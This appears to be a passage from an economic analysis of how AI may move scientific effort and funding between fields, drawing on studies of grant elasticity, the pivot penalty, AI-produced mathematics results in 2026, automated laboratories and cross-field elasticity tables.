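Scientists responded to money, but much more to familiarity. Being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an early version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

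One standard deviation is a small move. Myers's online appendix gives the example of a virologist whose latest project tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one a standard deviation further away would be a monkey trial of a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV). The virologist would want about four times the funding to choose the SIV trial over the dengue trial.

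The estimate may be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted grants to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so scientists may dislike some of the topics for other reasons. Myers (2024) reports in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that winners of targeted grants kept to their new direction and published at least as much as scientists funded through the open channel.

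Scientists who move into new subjects tend to produce less influential work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, compared the journals cited in each new paper with those the same researcher had cited before, across millions of papers. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to a researcher's past work were in the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2 per cent of the most distant papers. The gap has widened over five decades. Researchers whose work was already going badly may be more likely to switch, which would exaggerate the penalty, but the penalty also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed people into new subjects.

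Neither study covers a move as large as one from virology to topology. If switching to a different virus costs a million dollars a year, very few established scientists will switch from virology to topology for any amount a funder would pay. Students can choose a first field much more easily than established scientists can change fields, so the human workforce can still shift, but it would take decades.

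### Which of these costs apply to AI

Myers divides the obstacles to changing direction into equipment, which in biomedical research often costs more than $100,000 apiece, and what is in the scientist's head, such as knowledge and preferences. AI removes most of the second kind. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results from one OpenAI model in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. A mathematician would need years of study to contribute to all six fields, but the model only had to be given a different question for each.

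AI is still better at some fields than others. Agrawal and colleagues expect it to help most where it can learn from large amounts of data, and least where data are sparse and scientists have to rely on judgement. They also argue that the gains grow with the share of a field's scientists who are expert users of AI. If so, the supply of trained people still limits how fast a field can use the extra thinking AI provides.

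Funding rules don't change when AI does the work. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most of them devoted to a disease or an organ, and about 180 panels that review proposals by scientific area. To be reviewed and funded, an applicant must name both a scientific area and a disease area. Congress also regularly asks for work on particular diseases when it approves the NIH's budget. A cancer institute that saves money on data analysis will therefore spend it on more cancer research rather than on a field such as mathematics.

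AI companies can bypass these rules by funding research themselves. OpenAI didn't need a grant panel's approval for its thousands of mathematics problems. Its main constraint is that people have to read the results afterwards. DeBardeleben warns that work that is easy to generate could overwhelm journals and funding agencies.

Equipment and many of the people who run it remain as hard to move between fields as before. DeBardeleben points out that experimental scientists constantly judge whether an instrument is behaving normally or a specimen is typical. An automated system can operate the apparatus, but a laboratory still needs someone who understands how the apparatus fails. For the next few years, AI can make thinking easy to move while experimental capacity mostly stays where it is. This is the case with the lower ceilings in the earlier example of mathematics and medicine.

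### Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

AI's thinking has already gone into the fields where a computer can check the answer, and those fields have sped up dramatically.

OpenAI's collection of October 2026 is the largest single case. Its 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems posed, so the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. A failed attempt in mathematics uses only a little computing time, so a company can try every problem and keep the results that work. The same success rate would be poor for clinical trials, where each failure takes years and a group of patients.

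Thinking in mathematics has become very cheap. In August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the text its model generated to find the solutions at about $2,000, or $200 a result. US universities spend $1.2 billion a year on mathematics and statistics, which would buy six million results at that price. The $2,000 leaves out the cost of training the model and the work of the people who used it to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Harder problems also cost far more. OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time.

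The degree–diameter problem is an example of a whole topic moving fast. The goal is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known network for 126 combinations of these two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 entries. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst.

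Counting results overstates progress, as the same numbers show. Each of the 80 entries has only one current record, so better ones had already replaced at least 112 of the 192 new records by October. Someone who wants to use these networks gains 80 improvements, some of them small.

Theoretical computer science had an equally striking result that month. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time this takes grows essentially with the square of the list's length, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. They had also assumed that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network grows with the cube of the number of points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both assumptions. An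 internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

The new exponents are 1.9992 instead of 2, and 2.9995 instead of 3. For a list of a billion numbers, the first change saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the new method has no overheads. For a network of a million points, the second saves less than 1 per cent. Overturning two assumptions that theorists relied on is a major discovery, but software won't run noticeably faster unless later work lowers the exponents further.

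The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of primes below any number can differ from a standard estimate. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

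People still did part of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

DeBardeleben had expected checking, review and absorption to become the slow steps in mathematics. Checking the proof took one day, but absorbing it may take much longer because no readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to write one ran past 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that he called it unreadable. Mathematicians often value a great proof mainly for its new methods. They now know that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet apply the proof's methods to other problems. An AI system might be able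 to, since it doesn't need a human-readable version.

The 2026 record shows that AI can multiply output in fields that need almost no experiments. The first condition for removing the ceiling on overall progress, that at least one field needs essentially no experiments, looks much more realistic than it did in 2025. The record provides very little evidence on the second condition, that the cross-field elasticity ε is at least 1. Axios suggests that AI's mathematical ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but none of the 2026 results has had time to do so yet. Many number theorists had also spent decades proving what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so some of its consequences were available before the proof.

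### AI in the natural sciences

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* that AI has instead drawn effort within the natural sciences toward topics with plenty of existing data. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model classified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI. Experts who checked a sample largely agreed with its classifications.

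Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who use it start leading projects 1.4 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain part of these differences. But the advantage in papers and citations remains when Hao and colleagues compare people with similar early careers.

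To measure breadth, they placed each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of papers with and without AI and measured how much of the space each batch covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of it. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. How much researchers used AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders.

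The figure of almost 5 per cent compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers use older methods that depend on large datasets, such as image classifiers, so the pattern could weaken as scientists turn to language models that can reason about a problem with little data. Hao and colleagues find similar results for the most recent papers, but describe that evidence as preliminary.

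The study leaves out mathematics and computer science, so it can't show whether effort is leaving the laboratory sciences for them. It does point to a move toward existing data, which the simple contrast between thinking and experiments misses. When a scientist applies AI to an existing archive, thinking seems to replace experiments, but the supply of old data is finite. If everyone works on the richest archives and few people build new ones, the field will look flexible for some years and then become rigid, a risk that also applies to AlphaFold.

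James Evans, one of the study's authors, leads the University of Chicago group behind *The Thrill of Surprise*. The paper argues that major discoveries have tended to follow new ways of observing nature, and that AI should therefore expand what scientists can sense and test as well as how much they can think.

### Money for automated laboratories

Some investors are already funding that kind of expansion. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, launched in September 2025 with $300 million to build laboratories where AI chooses experiments and robots run them. Lila Sciences, which has a similar plan for biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. In November 2025 a US presidential order created the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data to AI and to review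 which of its laboratories could run AI-directed experiments.

The two companies' $850 million is a little over 0.1 per cent of what US companies spend on their own research in a year, but it is large compared with the $1.2 billion a year that goes to university mathematics and statistics.

One explanation is that experiments are becoming the scarcer input, as DeBardeleben expects. That is probably part of the reason.

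When thinking becomes plentiful, an extra experiment gains value even if thinking and experiments are good substitutes, because there is more thinking to make use of its result. So this gain in value doesn't show that the two are complements. The table below shows what happens when thinking increases a thousandfold in a field with a cognition share of 0.3 and a fixed number of experiments. The last column assumes that the field pays for each input according to what it adds.

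| Field-level elasticity (σ) | Research gained from one extra experiment, compared with today | Experiments' share of the field's costs (70% today) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 70% |
| 2 | 10 times | 7% |

An extra experiment yields more when the inputs are substitutes, because the whole field is then moving much faster. We can tell which case we are in from experiments' share of costs, which rises only when the two inputs are complements, but not from investment in laboratories, because investors would have good reason to build them in all three cases.

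There are other possible motives for this investment. Robots and AI are making some experiments cheaper to run, so investors may be responding to falling costs rather than to a growing shortage of experiments. Laboratories also produce data that nobody else has, and AI companies can train models on it. When the data is used this way, investment in experiments is partly a bet on better thinking by future AI systems. The US government also wants to stay ahead of rival countries.

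In AI research, thinking and experiments are growing together. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figures for mid-August 2026, when its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter had also reached a record. OpenAI had been adding computing power, which may explain part of the rise, and a higher count doesn't mean the experiments were better. Still, staff with much more thinking available chose to run more experiments, as they would if each one had become more useful.

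### Telling the three cases apart

The direction money and effort should move depends on whether ε is below σ, between σ and 1, or above 1. Suppose mathematical results become ten times cheaper relative to results in health research, and σ is 0.5 in both fields. The table shows what would happen to mathematics relative to health research once funders had fully adjusted.

| Cross-field elasticity (ε) | Results | Thinking and experiments used | Spending |
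|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 0.56 times | 0.18 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 1.8 times | 0.56 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |

US universities now spend $38.5 billion a year on health sciences and $1.2 billion on mathematics and statistics. If health spending stayed the same, mathematics would end up with about $0.2 billion in the first case, $0.7 billion in the second and $12 billion in the third.

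Results in mathematics grow faster than those in health research in every row, so rapid growth in theorems is not evidence for a high ε. A fall in the cost of a theorem isn't evidence either, because it is what causes the other changes. Estimating ε requires both the change in relative cost and the change in relative spending. For small changes, ε is 1 plus the ratio of the percentage rise in relative spending to the percentage fall in relative cost. If theorems became 10 per cent cheaper relative to medical results and spending on them fell by 5 per cent relative to medicine, ε would be about 0.5.

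Staff numbers are harder to interpret, because AI can take over a field's thinking while its staff shrinks. A mathematics department that halved its staff might be doing far more thinking than before. Hao and colleagues find that teams using AI have 31 per cent fewer junior scientists on average, but only 11 per cent fewer established ones. A better measure would combine people's work with AI's, but that would require AI companies to publish how much computing they devote to each field.

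On present evidence, AI's thinking is moving into mathematics and theoretical computer science. Taken at face value, this rules out the first row, in which thinking would move toward health research. The spending data don't yet show whether budgets are following. The latest university figures cover fiscal year 2024, before any of the results of 2026, and most grants run for several years. Mathematicians can also obtain some results for a few hundred dollars each, so output could grow enormously with no increase in spending. The data so far best fit the second row, since effort is moving toward mathematics and there is little sign that money is. But a few years of unchanged budgets would also fit an ε of 2 if funders are slow to respond.

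Even the evidence against the first row is weak. AI companies have reasons to work on mathematics other than demand for the theorems. A proof checker can show within hours whether a proof is valid, which makes mathematics convenient for testing a model and training the next one. Solving a famous problem also brings publicity. If these motives explain most of the effort, it could shrink once companies have demonstrated what their models can do, and ε could still be low.

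If companies began to spend billions on mathematics for the same reasons, that could lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that ε is above 1. Spending by funders who pay only for the results would be better evidence. If health agencies or manufacturers moved money from trials and test rigs into mathematics because it had become a cheaper way to reach their goals, ε would be high for the kinds of progress they care about. The investment in automated laboratories suggests that at least some funders who want new drugs and materials are instead paying for more experiments.
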